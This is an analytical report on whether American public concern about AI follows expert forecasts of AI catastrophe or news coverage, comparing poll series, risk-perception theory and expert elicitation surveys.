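# Does public alarm about AI follow expert risk estimates or news coverage?

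## What it would mean for public alarm to track experts or the news

Pollsters in the United States have regularly asked the public about artificial intelligence (AI) since about 2021, including whether people feel concerned or excited, how likely particular harms seem, and what the government should do. Over the same period, other researchers have asked specialists about AI's risks, and still others have counted and classified news stories about AI. Comparing these results can help show whether public worry follows the judgement of people who study AI, the news, or something else, such as experience at work or distrust of technology companies. This matters for policy because a government that responds to public worry is also responding to whatever drives it. Most of the evidence is American. Of the 251 studies of public attitudes to AI that Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025) reviewed in *Perceptions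 of AI Across Sectors*, 28.3% concerned the United States and 9.6% concerned Germany, the next most studied country.

In June 2026 the Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 US adults how the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel. Of these, 52% felt more concerned than excited, 9% felt more excited than concerned, and 37% felt both equally. AI specialists lean much less towards concern. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) compares how academic AI experts and the public rated the same AI scenarios. The experts' ratings ranged from safe to risky, while the public rated most scenarios towards the risky end.

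On some questions the public gives lower odds of disaster than experts do, although these figures would suggest the opposite. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) survey asked for the probability that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert said 62%, and the median superforecaster (a person with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in past tournaments) said 70%. The public said 35%.

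### Concern, risk estimates and salience

The two results are compatible because Pew and the Forecasting Research Institute measured different things. Pew measured *concern*, which is how worried people say they are. Concern is a feeling and need not match any probability. Pew also asked people to weigh concern against excitement, so someone who feels both strongly gives the same answer as someone who feels both mildly. The Forecasting Research Institute measured a *risk estimate*, which is the probability a person gives to a stated harm by a stated date. A third quantity, *salience*, is how important a person considers an issue compared with other issues, for example when deciding how to vote.

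Suppose Denise, a hospital billing clerk, answers all three kinds of question. She is very concerned about AI because her employer has started using it for work she does and her father keeps falling for fake videos. She puts the chance that AI will kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at one in a thousand. She says rent and health insurance will decide her vote. Denise would be among the alarmed in a poll on concern but among the optimists in a forecasting survey, and a candidate would not win her vote by campaigning on AI.

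Even careful writers can treat concern about a risk as belief that it exists. In a Quinnipiac University poll of September 2026, 35% of Americans were somewhat concerned, and 38% very concerned, that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, added the two figures and wrote that 73% of Americans believe there is such a risk. This is fair in a weak sense, since few people worry about something they think is impossible. But the answers don't show how likely people think the risk is, because someone who puts it at 0.1% and someone who puts it at 50% could both be "very concerned".

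Pollsters can ask about the quantities separately. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience of a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that Soares co-wrote. They asked people how likely unimpeded AI development was to lead to extinction or severe disempowerment, how confident they were in that estimate, and whether they saw the problem as a global priority. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the event, the median probability rose from 50% to 70%, while agreement on priority rose from 93% to 96%. The audience was self-selected, and agreement on priority had almost no room to rise. Even so, a poll on priority alone would have missed the 20-point rise in the median probability.

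### Level, ranking and change

*Tracking* means that public opinion agrees with either expert estimates or news coverage. There are three kinds of agreement, and opinion can show one without the others.

Tracking in *level* means that the two are about the same size. On the 2050 question they are not, since the public's figure is 35% and the experts' is 62%. Those figures can be compared because both are probabilities. Levels of concern can be compared only where a pollster asks experts the same question. Public concern and news coverage can hardly be compared in level at all, since no number of articles corresponds to 52% of adults being concerned. The nearest equivalent is a match in tone. *AI as We Describe It* (2025) cites evidence in its literature review that public attitudes to a new technology can "mirror the news media's stance", but it also describes coverage of emerging technologies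 as broadly positive. If coverage of AI is positive too, Americans in 2026 are not mirroring it.

Public alarm tracks expert estimates or news coverage in *ranking* if the risks fall in the same order on both measures. Suppose experts rate three risks at 10, 40 and 70 on a hundred-point scale, and the public rates them at 60, 65 and 75. The levels differ widely, but the order is the same. The public ratings in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* are also close together, but that alone doesn't show that the public has its priorities wrong.

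Tracking in *change* means that public opinion rises and falls with expert estimates or news coverage, perhaps after a delay. If *P(t)* is the public's estimate at time *t* and *E(t)* is the experts', level tracking requires *P(t) − E(t)* to stay near zero, while change tracking requires *P(t) − P(t−1)* to rise and fall with *E(t) − E(t−1)*. A public whose estimate was always half the experts' would track change perfectly but would not track level. Change over time is the most useful evidence about causes, because a cause has to change before its effect or at the same time. It can also mislead, because any two quantities that both rise for five years will correlate even if they are unrelated.

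### Ideas from earlier research

Researchers studied how people come to worry about public issues and technologies long before pollsters asked about AI. Four of their ideas recur in the literature on AI.

*Agenda setting* is the effect of the amount of news coverage on which issues people think about. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw published the first test of this idea in 1972. During the 1968 presidential campaign, they asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, which issues mattered most, and compared the answers with the issues covered most in the news available to them. The two rankings were almost the same. McCombs reports in *The Agenda-Setting Role of the Mass Media* that most later comparisons give correlations of +0.50 or better, where +1 is perfect agreement. For the 1960s, news magazine coverage correlated at +0.78 with Gallup's polls on the country's most important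 problem. These findings concern how people rank issues by salience, so they give no direct reason to expect that more stories about AI will raise anyone's estimate of the danger.

*News framing* concerns which aspects of a subject a story stresses. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, describes it as selecting parts of a perceived reality and making them more noticeable, to promote a particular view of the problem, its cause, its morality or its remedy. What a story leaves out matters as much. Entman's main illustration is an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky on a disease expected to kill 600 people. When the experimenters described a programme as saving 200 people for certain, 72% chose it over a gamble. When they described the same programme as one in which 400 people would die, 22% chose it. Entman also warns that a frame in a text may have no influence on readers, who bring their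 own ideas to it, so counting frightening headlines does not measure how frightened readers are. Framing has become harder to distinguish from agenda setting over time, as agenda-setting research has spread from the prominence of issues to the attributes that stories emphasise (Weaver, McCombs and Shaw, 2004).

In *Perception of Risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic found that lay judgements of a technology's risk depend heavily on dread, meaning a sense of uncontrollable and catastrophic harm, and on unfamiliarity. Experts' judgements were closer to expected deaths. In one comparison, members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it twentieth. AI is new, few people can see how it works, and some scenarios for it end in mass death, so Slovic's findings suggest that it would frighten people even without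 much news coverage.

Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) tried to join these strands in *The Social Amplification of Risk*. They describe information about a hazard passing through "amplification stations" that can strengthen or weaken it. These stations include scientists, news media, public agencies, activist groups and circles of friends. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant was likely to kill nobody, but it led to stricter regulation and greater opposition to nuclear power. Indoor radon and smoking drew little alarm, although they do kill people. Kasperson and colleagues say that a risk can be amplified by the volume of information about it, its drama, its symbolic associations and open dispute. When experts argue in public, people doubt that anyone understands the hazard, and if they already fear it, they are likely to fear it more.

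### What each explanation predicts

If the public follows experts, public alarm should rise and fall with expert risk estimates. Falling when experts become less worried is the harder test. People who know what experts think should also hold views closer to theirs than people who don't. However, public concern might rise because experts have begun to disagree more, even if their median estimate hasn't changed. The public would then be responding to experts but not tracking them in any of these senses.

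If the public follows the news, opinion should move with the amount or tone of coverage, and it should move more among heavy news users than light ones. According to agenda-setting theory, more stories about AI, even cheerful ones, should make it more salient. Framing theory suggests that darker stories should raise concern even if the total number of stories stays the same. Comparing heavy and light users is especially useful because a general change in the national mood would affect both groups.

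Public opinion may also follow neither experts nor the news. A translator who loses clients to a chatbot has reason to worry even when the news is about something else. Trust may also matter. Biały and colleagues point out that a patient's trust in AI diagnosis may come from trust in the health system as well as from the software's accuracy. If experience and trust shape opinion most, it should differ a good deal between groups and be only weakly related to expert surveys or counts of news stories. This prediction is hard to confirm, because measuring expert views or news coverage badly would also make the relationship look weak.

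### Why the explanations are hard to separate

Experts supply much of the news about AI. When a well-known scientist warns that AI could kill everyone, the warning is both an expert judgement and a news story. If public concern rises that week, the rise fits either explanation. Hardly anyone outside the field reads expert surveys, so the public could follow expert opinion only through an intermediary, most obviously the press.

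The same events also move the public, experts and the news at once. In Pew Research Center polls, the share of adults more concerned than excited rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, and it has stayed close to that since. Between those two polls, ChatGPT became widely known, hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war, and newspapers covered both. We cannot tell from one jump which of these caused it. Experts also answer surveys while events are unfolding. While the Forecasting Research Institute was collecting answers for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the evaluation group METR added a preview of Anthropic's new Mythos model to the benchmark that the forecasters were being asked about.

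Public worry can also influence expert assessment. Kasperson and colleagues give the example of the US Environmental Protection Agency's 1984 assessment of the fumigant ethylene dibromide. The agency knew that leaded petrol was a significant source of exposure, but it concentrated on food and groundwater, where public anxiety was greatest. As a result, the public heard about cancer risks from food and water but not from the air.

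*Shifting public opinion on climate change* (Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins, 2012) combined 74 surveys into a quarterly measure of US concern about climate change from 2002 to 2010. Signals from political leaders and the state of the economy had the largest effects on concern. News coverage also mattered, but it depended largely on those same two factors. The spread of scientific information had a minimal effect. Comparing only coverage with concern would therefore have credited the press with effects that came from politicians. The result also depends on the choice of method. When Brulle and colleagues added the previous quarter's concern to the model, every other factor lost statistical significance, and they left that measure out on technical grounds. Their nine years of quarterly data are still a much longer record than the Pew series on AI, which has six readings.

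### Experts as a disputed yardstick

For familiar hazards such as floods, researchers can compare people's guesses about deaths with death records. A mismatch between belief and actual frequency is called *miscalibration*. No such records exist for an AI catastrophe, so researchers instead use expert estimates, which are themselves disputed.

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor reject outright the use of probability estimates for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss. There are no past cases from which to calculate a rate and no settled theory from which to derive one. The estimates therefore rest on personal judgement, and in their view expressing it as a percentage makes it look like a measurement. People who defend such forecasts reply that governments have to decide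 before the outcome is known, and that others can at least challenge a stated number. That is a good reason to collect estimates, but a weaker reason to treat the public as wrong for disagreeing with them.

Experts also disagree widely. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), disagreement between experts accounts for about half of the total variation in forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounts for the other half. The median doesn't show this variation, and it changes with the assumptions in the question. The median expert put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow up to 2030 and at 10% if it is rapid. The Forecasting Research Institute defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of people alive within a five-year period.

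Past accuracy gives only limited reason to trust expert forecasts. In 2022 the institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts to forecast long-term dangers, and in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* it scored them on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The two groups did about equally well overall. But according to the institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, participants underestimated AI progress, superforecasters most of all. This does not prove that they underestimated the danger, but the experts' own figures put the danger higher if progress is faster.

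A deeper objection is that experts and the public may be answering different questions. A guide to risk controversies from the US National Academies calls the distinction between "actual" and "perceived" risk misconceived, and describes laypeople and experts as solving different problems. An expert may be thinking of expected deaths, while a citizen asks who profits, who gets hurt and whether anyone is in control. Kasperson and colleagues go further and deny that there is a "true" risk apart from a socially distorted one. This seems too strong for risk estimates, since an AI-driven event either will or will not have killed 50 people by the end of 2050. But they have a point about concern, because even if an expert can put the chance of catastrophe at 5%, no expertise settles how worried a person ought to be about it.

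## Repeated polls of public concern since 2021

Good records of how public worry about AI has changed are scarce, which makes it hard to study what drives it. *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* (Our World in Data, 2026) notes that most surveys cover only a single date. A few US pollsters have repeated the same question over several years, but their results do not all follow the same trend.

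### One jump and a plateau

The Pew Research Center has asked US adults six times how the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel.

| Survey dates | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 12–18 December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 31 July–6 August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 12–18 August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
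| 9–15 June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 22–28 June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Almost all of the increase in concern came between two surveys less than eight months apart. The share more concerned than excited rose by 14 points, while the share with evenly mixed feelings fell by 10 and the share more excited fell by 5. On balance, most of the increase came from the group with mixed feelings, though these totals can't show which individuals changed their minds. The four readings since have stayed between 50% and 52%, and sampling error alone could produce differences that small.

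Pew worded its question differently in 2021. It first told people that AI programs "are designed to learn tasks that humans typically do", gave recognizing speech and pictures as examples, and then asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs". From 2022 it asked simply about "artificial intelligence (AI)". The mundane examples may have lowered concern in 2021. But the figure rose by only one point when the wording changed, and the 14-point jump came between two surveys with the same wording.

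People's feelings can keep changing while this series stays flat, because someone who was slightly more concerned than excited in 2023 and is frightened in 2026 gives the same answer both times. The national figure also combines groups that moved in opposite directions. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) shows that concern among adults under 30 was still rising in 2026.

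### Series that kept moving

Gallup and Bentley University ask Americans whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of both. According to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 40% chose "more harm" in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. Pew's figure also fell and recovered over those years, but by only two points, possibly because Pew asks about a feeling while Gallup asks for a judgement about effects. A person can think AI's benefits balance its harms and still be uneasy about it.

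Doubts about AI's performance do not explain why Americans have soured on it. Gallup found that between 2023 and 2026, the share who think AI drives a car worse than people do fell seven points, and the share who think it gives worse financial advice fell six. The share who see more harm than good in AI was almost the same in 2026 as in 2023.

The Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) recorded a faster change. The share of adults who thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. Much of the increase may have come from people making up their minds, because the share with no opinion fell from 18% to 11%, while the share expecting more good than harm fell only from 38% to 34%. Expectations of harm rose even though the share who said that AI currently affected their daily lives a lot was 21% in both surveys.

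YouGov's polls suggest that Americans became more pessimistic about AI in the first half of 2025. The share who expected AI's effects on society to be negative rose from 34% in December 2024 to 40% in March 2025 and 47% in June (YouGov, 2025). It was 46% in a survey conducted from 31 March to 2 April 2026 (YouGov, 2026).

YouGov has also asked since April 2023 how concerned people are that AI will cause the end of the human race. The share who were very or somewhat concerned fell from 46% that month to 36% in a poll of November and December 2024, as summarised by MarketingProfs. It then rose to 37% in March 2025, 43% in June 2025 and 45% in spring 2026. The polls had about 1,100 respondents and a margin of error of about four points, so the ten-point fall and most of the later rise are too large to be due to chance. The difference between the last two readings is within the margin of error.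 Concern about extinction was no higher in spring 2026 than three years earlier, although AI systems had become far more capable.

### Expected job losses

Expectations about jobs have shifted more consistently, with more people expecting losses. In August 2024, 64% of adults told the Pew Research Center that AI would lead to fewer US jobs over the next 20 years, and in June 2026, 71% did. Gallup asks about the next ten years, and its figure was 75% in an earlier poll, 73% in 2025 and 79% in 2026. The share telling the Quinnipiac University Poll that AI would reduce job opportunities rose from 56% to 70% in eleven months. These pollsters used different wording and time horizons, so their agreement on the direction is better evidence than any single series.

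Many Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs but don't think it does more harm than good overall. In 2025, when Gallup's "more harm" figure was at its low of 31%, nearly three quarters of Americans still expected fewer jobs.

In both YouGov and Quinnipiac University polls, far fewer people worry about their own work than expect jobs to disappear across the country. YouGov found that 35% of workers were concerned in July 2023 that they would lose their job, hours or pay because of AI, and the share was almost unchanged in June 2025 (35%) and spring 2026 (36%). But Quinnipiac found that the share of employed adults concerned that AI might make their job obsolete rose recently, from 21% in April 2025 to 30% in March 2026, after standing at 24% in May 2023.

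In YouGov's spring 2026 survey, 64% expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs, but 74% said that neither they nor anyone they knew had lost work or pay to it, and only 2% said they had themselves. Experience at work may explain some individuals' worry, but the belief that AI will cut jobs across the country must come largely from other sources.

### What a "how concerned are you" question measures

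Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". The figure for YouGov's extinction question about six months earlier was 45%.

The wording differs enough to matter. YouGov asked about the possibility that AI "will cause the end of the human race", which is a stronger claim than that AI could potentially threaten survival. YouGov also offered "not sure", which 18% chose, while only about 2% of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no answer. Quinnipiac polled after a run of warnings about rogue AI agents. Nobody can say how much each of these differences contributes to the 28-point gap. Quinnipiac published no earlier result for the survival question alongside the 73%, so the figure is not evidence of a rise. Its respondents were not thinking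 only of AI acting on its own. When asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents.

The survey researcher David Moss raised the more basic objection that "concerned" in YouGov's question is ambiguous. Some people may mean that they think extinction is likely, and others that it would be terrible if it happened, which is one reason people with very different risk estimates can give the same answer. Moss also argued that people do not take survey questions literally, but guess what the pollster wants to know and may use their answer to signal a general attitude to AI. He expected this to raise reported concern slightly.

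In April 2023, YouGov asked about AI and eight other possible causes of human extinction, with separate questions on likelihood and concern. The answers give a rough check on whether concern reflects likelihood or only how bad extinction would be. Although all nine causes end the same way, 66% of people were concerned about nuclear weapons, 46% about AI and 37% about an asteroid, so likelihood clearly affects the answers. But 25% were at least somewhat concerned that an alien invasion would end humanity, so a sizeable minority will say they are concerned about almost anything a pollster names.

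Asking people how likely a threat is can give quite different results from asking how concerned they are. In the poll, 62% thought it at least somewhat likely that an act of God would wipe out humanity, but only 42% were concerned about it. For AI the two figures were almost the same, with 44% thinking it at least somewhat likely and 46% concerned. That match is hard to interpret, because "somewhat likely" might mean 5% to one person and 60% to another, and answers depend heavily on the deadline. In the same poll, 18% thought the human race at least somewhat likely to end within ten years, and 51% thought so for the next thousand.

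Naming a cause also raises concern. Early in the 2023 poll, before naming any causes, YouGov asked about the end of the human race in general, and 43% were concerned. Later in the poll, 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons ending it, although anyone worried about that should also be worried about the end of humanity in general. YouGov compared this to the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a detailed scenario more probable than the broader category that contains it. So people will report more worry about AI when a poll names it than when they have to bring it up themselves.

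Other features of the wording made little difference. When YouGov first asked 20,810 adults its extinction question, it did so just after a question that mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity", and critics suspected that this had frightened people. YouGov then removed the earlier question and let people say that extinction by AI was impossible. The share concerned was again 46%.

A question about likelihood gets closer to a risk estimate than a question about concern. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll from May and June 2026 in which 27% of registered voters thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, well below YouGov's 45% and Quinnipiac's 73%. Asking for a probability by a stated date gets closer still. In April 2023 the research group Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 US adults about the risk of extinction within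 10 and 50 years, and asked separately how worried they were.

### Middle answers and opt-in panels

Pollsters can change the apparent balance of opinion by offering a middle answer. Roser compared five recent US surveys to see how much the results depended on the question. Four of them, from Pew, Gallup, Quinnipiac and the Annenberg Public Policy Center (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), report negative and positive totals that can be compared directly.

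| Survey | Subject of the question | Negative | Middle answer | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | Feelings about AI in daily life | 52% | 37% | 9% |
| Gallup, May 2026 | Harm and good overall | 39% | 52% | 9% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | Impact on the US over ten years | 39% | 35% | 18% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, March 2026 | Harm and good in daily life | 55% | Not offered | 34% |

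In each survey, more people are negative than positive about AI, which is Roser's main conclusion. The ratio of negative to positive views is much less certain. It is nearly six to one in Pew's survey and less than two to one in Quinnipiac's, where people with mixed views had to choose a side or give no opinion. A journalist could use the same table to report either that most Americans are negative about AI or that four in ten are. In the fifth survey, by Ipsos, people with the strongest views also lean negative, with 17% calling AI extremely bad for society and 2% extremely good.

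Since the four questions also differ in subject, the middle answer may not explain all of this. Two polls by one company, less than a month apart, give a cleaner comparison. In early March 2026, YouGov (2026) asked whether AI's effects on society would be entirely or mostly negative, entirely or mostly positive, or equally positive and negative. 47% chose negative, 16% positive and 27% equal. At the end of the month, YouGov replaced "entirely" and "mostly" with "very" and "somewhat", and made the middle answer "neither positive nor negative". 46% then chose negative, 31% positive and 17% the middle. The new labels nearly doubled the positive share but barely changed the negative share, which suggests that favourable opinions of AI are mild and that "mostly positive" overstates them.

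*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September 2026 survey of 2,140 adults. In it, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States and 8% too slowly. Only a quarter chose the middle option, "about the right pace."

How pollsters find their respondents also affects the results. All five surveys in Roser's comparison used a *probability sample*, drawing people at random from the population, either by dialling random telephone numbers or by recruiting a panel, mostly through letters to random addresses. YouGov uses an *opt-in panel*, which anyone can join, and pays its members. Roser left such polls out, and gives an extreme example of how misleading they can be. In one opt-in poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew put the same question to its random panel, 3% did.

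Careless answers distort figures for rare opinions the most. If one respondent in ten ticks yes or no at random to finish quickly, an opinion that 3% of people hold will show up at 7.7%, while one that 45% hold will show up at 45.5%. YouGov's figure on extinction is therefore less affected than claims about small minorities. People who join online panels may also differ from everyone else in ways that affect their views of AI. In YouGov's 2023 poll, 63% of frequent AI users were concerned about extinction, against 37% of people who never used AI. If the panel contained too many AI users, the national figure would be too high, and weighting by age, race and education would not fully correct it. But a bias that stays about the same from year to year does not distort the trend, so YouGov's fall and recovery are more trustworthy than its exact percentages.

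### Other countries

The American pattern is not universal. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026), a chapter of its annual AI Index, reports on a survey in more than 30 countries. The share of respondents who thought that AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025. The share who said these products made them nervous also rose, to 52%. People can become more hopeful and more anxious at once, but Pew's question can't measure this because respondents must weigh one feeling against the other. Nervousness rose most in India, by 14 points, while excitement there rose by two.

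Stanford HAI describes Southeast Asia as among the most optimistic regions and reports that more than 80% of people in Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore expect AI to change their lives profoundly within three to five years. This is weak evidence of optimism, since a person can expect profound change and dread it. Comparisons between countries also depend on how readily people agree with survey statements of any kind. Japanese respondents had some of the lowest agreement rates on a list that covered both excitement and nervousness, which may reflect how they answer surveys as much as how they feel about AI.

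British opinion looks closer to American opinion. In April 2026, King's College London (2026) found that 41% of 2,000 UK respondents were afraid of AI and 24% thought it positive for humanity. Trends may still differ between the two countries even where levels are similar, so the 2023 jump in American concern does not show that concern rose worldwide.

### Direction, timing and cause

Repeated polls are most useful for ruling out explanations. The jump in Pew's series was complete by August 2023, so no later event can have caused it. YouGov's first extinction polls found 46% concerned in April 2023, the month before AI researchers and executives signed their statement on extinction risk. The statement therefore did not cause that initial concern, though it may have sustained it.

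Infrequent polls can miss changes in concern, which limits what can be learned from timing. If YouGov had asked its extinction question only in April 2023 and spring 2026, it would have found 46% and 45% and missed the ten-point fall in between. Pew has polled roughly once a year, so its plateau could hide rises and falls that each lasted a few months.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed the same 1,241 adults in early 2026 and again in the summer, so changes in their answers can't come from having drawn a different sample. In the full samples, the share expecting AI to have a negative impact on the country went from 42% to 39%, which is within the margin of error. Over the same four months, opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49% to 61%. The survey could therefore detect a change in opinion, and general expectations about AI had not changed much. But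 it could not show whether electricity bills, local campaigns or news stories had turned people against data centres.

A trend in concern does not reliably show a trend in risk estimates. When the share of people concerned about extinction in YouGov's polls rose from 36% to 45%, people may have come to think extinction more likely. They may also have kept the same estimate and worried about it more, or heard enough about AI to move from "not sure" to "somewhat concerned". Comparing public and expert estimates of the danger requires surveys that ask both groups for a probability.

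## Expert surveys and forecasting panels

An *expert elicitation* is a structured survey in which specialists estimate probabilities or dates. Estimates from five of these surveys since 2022 range from 2% to 25% for the chance of some very bad outcome. Part of that spread is real disagreement, and much of the rest comes from whom the organisers asked and which outcome they described.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

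The Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 and surveys its members about once a month. Murphy and colleagues wanted the experts policymakers would be most likely to consult. They listed highly cited computer scientists, economists who study technology, staff at AI companies and researchers at policy institutes, and let invitees recommend others. The first three surveys included 339 experts: 119 in policy, 76 in computer science, 76 in industry and 68 in economics. Sixty superforecasters and a sample of the public answer the same questions.

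Most LEAP questions concern outcomes that anyone can check within a few years, such as benchmark scores and electricity use. Members see exact definitions and past data, and explain their forecasts in writing. Experts earn about $167 per survey and can win prizes for accuracy, and the median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys. This should make their answers more careful than those in an ordinary poll, although a prize for accuracy is a weak incentive on a question about 2100. Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote the paper, has argued elsewhere that governments should not base policy on probabilities of existential risk.

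The expert survey of May and June 2026 described two futures. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers, and in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 with slow progress, and at 1%, 5% and 10% with rapid progress. The estimated risk with rapid progress is therefore about twelve times as high for 2030 and five times as high for 2050 and 2100.

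With rapid AI progress, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15% and attributed about two-thirds of that risk to AI. With slow progress, AI's share was about 30%. Forecasters on both sides explained the difference by saying that faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity, and some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws first.

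These estimates are conditional, so combining them into a single figure requires a probability for each future. In LEAP's first survey, experts predicted what percentage of LEAP members would say, at the end of 2030, that the rapid scenario best matched reality. Murphy and colleagues originally reported the average answer, 23%, as the chance experts gave to rapid progress by 2030, but a predicted share of the panel is not a probability that the scenario will occur. A member who is certain that 30% of the panel will choose a scenario answers 30%, and so does a member who thinks that result only slightly more likely than not. Similarly, predicting that a candidate will get 55% of the vote is different from giving her a 55% chance of winning.

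After readers pointed this out, the institute corrected its report in December 2025 to say that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. A co-author defended the unusual wording because it lets the institute score and reward forecasts about a matter of judgement. That is a fair reason to ask the question, but the answers still can't be used to weight the 2% and the 10%.

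### Other groups and other definitions

The institute had asked about the same kind of catastrophe four years earlier, in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the 169 forecasters worked through four stages over four months, with rewards for accuracy and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts. Their final forecasts date from 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12%, and the median superforecaster at about 2%. The two groups had spent months reading each other's arguments, so the sixfold gap is unlikely to come from a simple misunderstanding.

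AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, surveys a much larger and less hand-picked group. In autumn 2023, it asked 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences to divide 100% probability among five possible long-run effects of advanced AI on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad". The median researcher gave 5% to "extremely bad", for which the survey's example was human extinction. The question gave no time frame, and respondents had to decide what else would count as extremely bad.

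Estimates are much higher when harm is defined much more broadly. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a late-2025 Delphi study of 272 experts. In a Delphi study, participants give ratings and reasons anonymously, see what the others wrote, and can then revise their answers. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the panel included professors, policymakers, staff of government AI safety institutes, and risk managers from banks and other large companies. The panel judged 24 risks, and each expert rated the severity only of risks they knew about.

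For 18 of the 24, the average probability of a "catastrophic" outcome by 2030 was at least 10%, assuming no new efforts to reduce AI risks. It was highest for dangerous AI capabilities, at 21.5%, and for cyberattacks and weapons, at 21.0%. But an outcome counted as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on a similar scale, such as the collapse of democratic norms. Saeri and colleagues note that the 2022 tournament used a threshold of about 800 million deaths and produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% for 2030. They also warn that the 18 figures do not imply a high chance of at least one catastrophe, because they did not ask about that chance and catastrophic outcomes are probably correlated.

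LEAP's estimates allow a rough check on whether the definition explains the gap. Its experts put the chance of an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050 at 62%, and the chance that such an event, if it happens, comes by 2031 at one in four. Multiplying the two gives about 16%, close to the Delphi figures for the most severe risks. The definitions still differ, since 50 deaths is a very low threshold and LEAP did not count harm to democracy, but the two panels' estimates look much closer when both consider a $100 billion loss.

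The highest estimates come from people who work on existential risk. In February 2026, 59 attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in that field, answered a survey and agreed to have their answers published. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%. The question did not mention AI, so the figure covers every cause. It also combines two outcomes that some respondents considered very different. One respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, and added that disempowerment might not make the future bad.

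| Survey | Who answered | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament, 2022 | Experts | AI catastrophe by 2100 | 12% (median) |
| Tournament, 2022 | Superforecasters | AI catastrophe by 2100 | About 2% (median) |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Published AI researchers | "Extremely bad" long-run effect of AI, no deadline | 5% (median) |
| Delphi study, late 2025 | Experts on dangerous AI capabilities | Over a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or similar harm by 2030 | 21.5% (mean) |
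| Summit survey, February 2026 | Leaders in existential risk | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause before 2100 | 25% (median) |
| LEAP, May–June 2026 | Experts | AI catastrophe by 2100, slow progress | 2% (median) |
| LEAP, May–June 2026 | Experts | AI catastrophe by 2100, rapid progress | 10% (median) |

No group in the table answered the same question twice, so the fall, rise and second fall in the figures over time may not reflect changes in expert alarm. The table also mixes means and medians. A few very high answers raise a mean but barely move a median, and in the summit survey the mean was 34% and the median was 25%.

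### Disagreement among experts

Individual answers within each group vary more widely than the medians in the table, so a newspaper could find a qualified person to support almost any number. At the summit, the middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and nine of the 59 respondents gave 70% or more. In the tournament, the middle 90% of estimates for human extinction from AI by 2100 ran from less than one in a million to 37%, excluding the seven people who answered zero.

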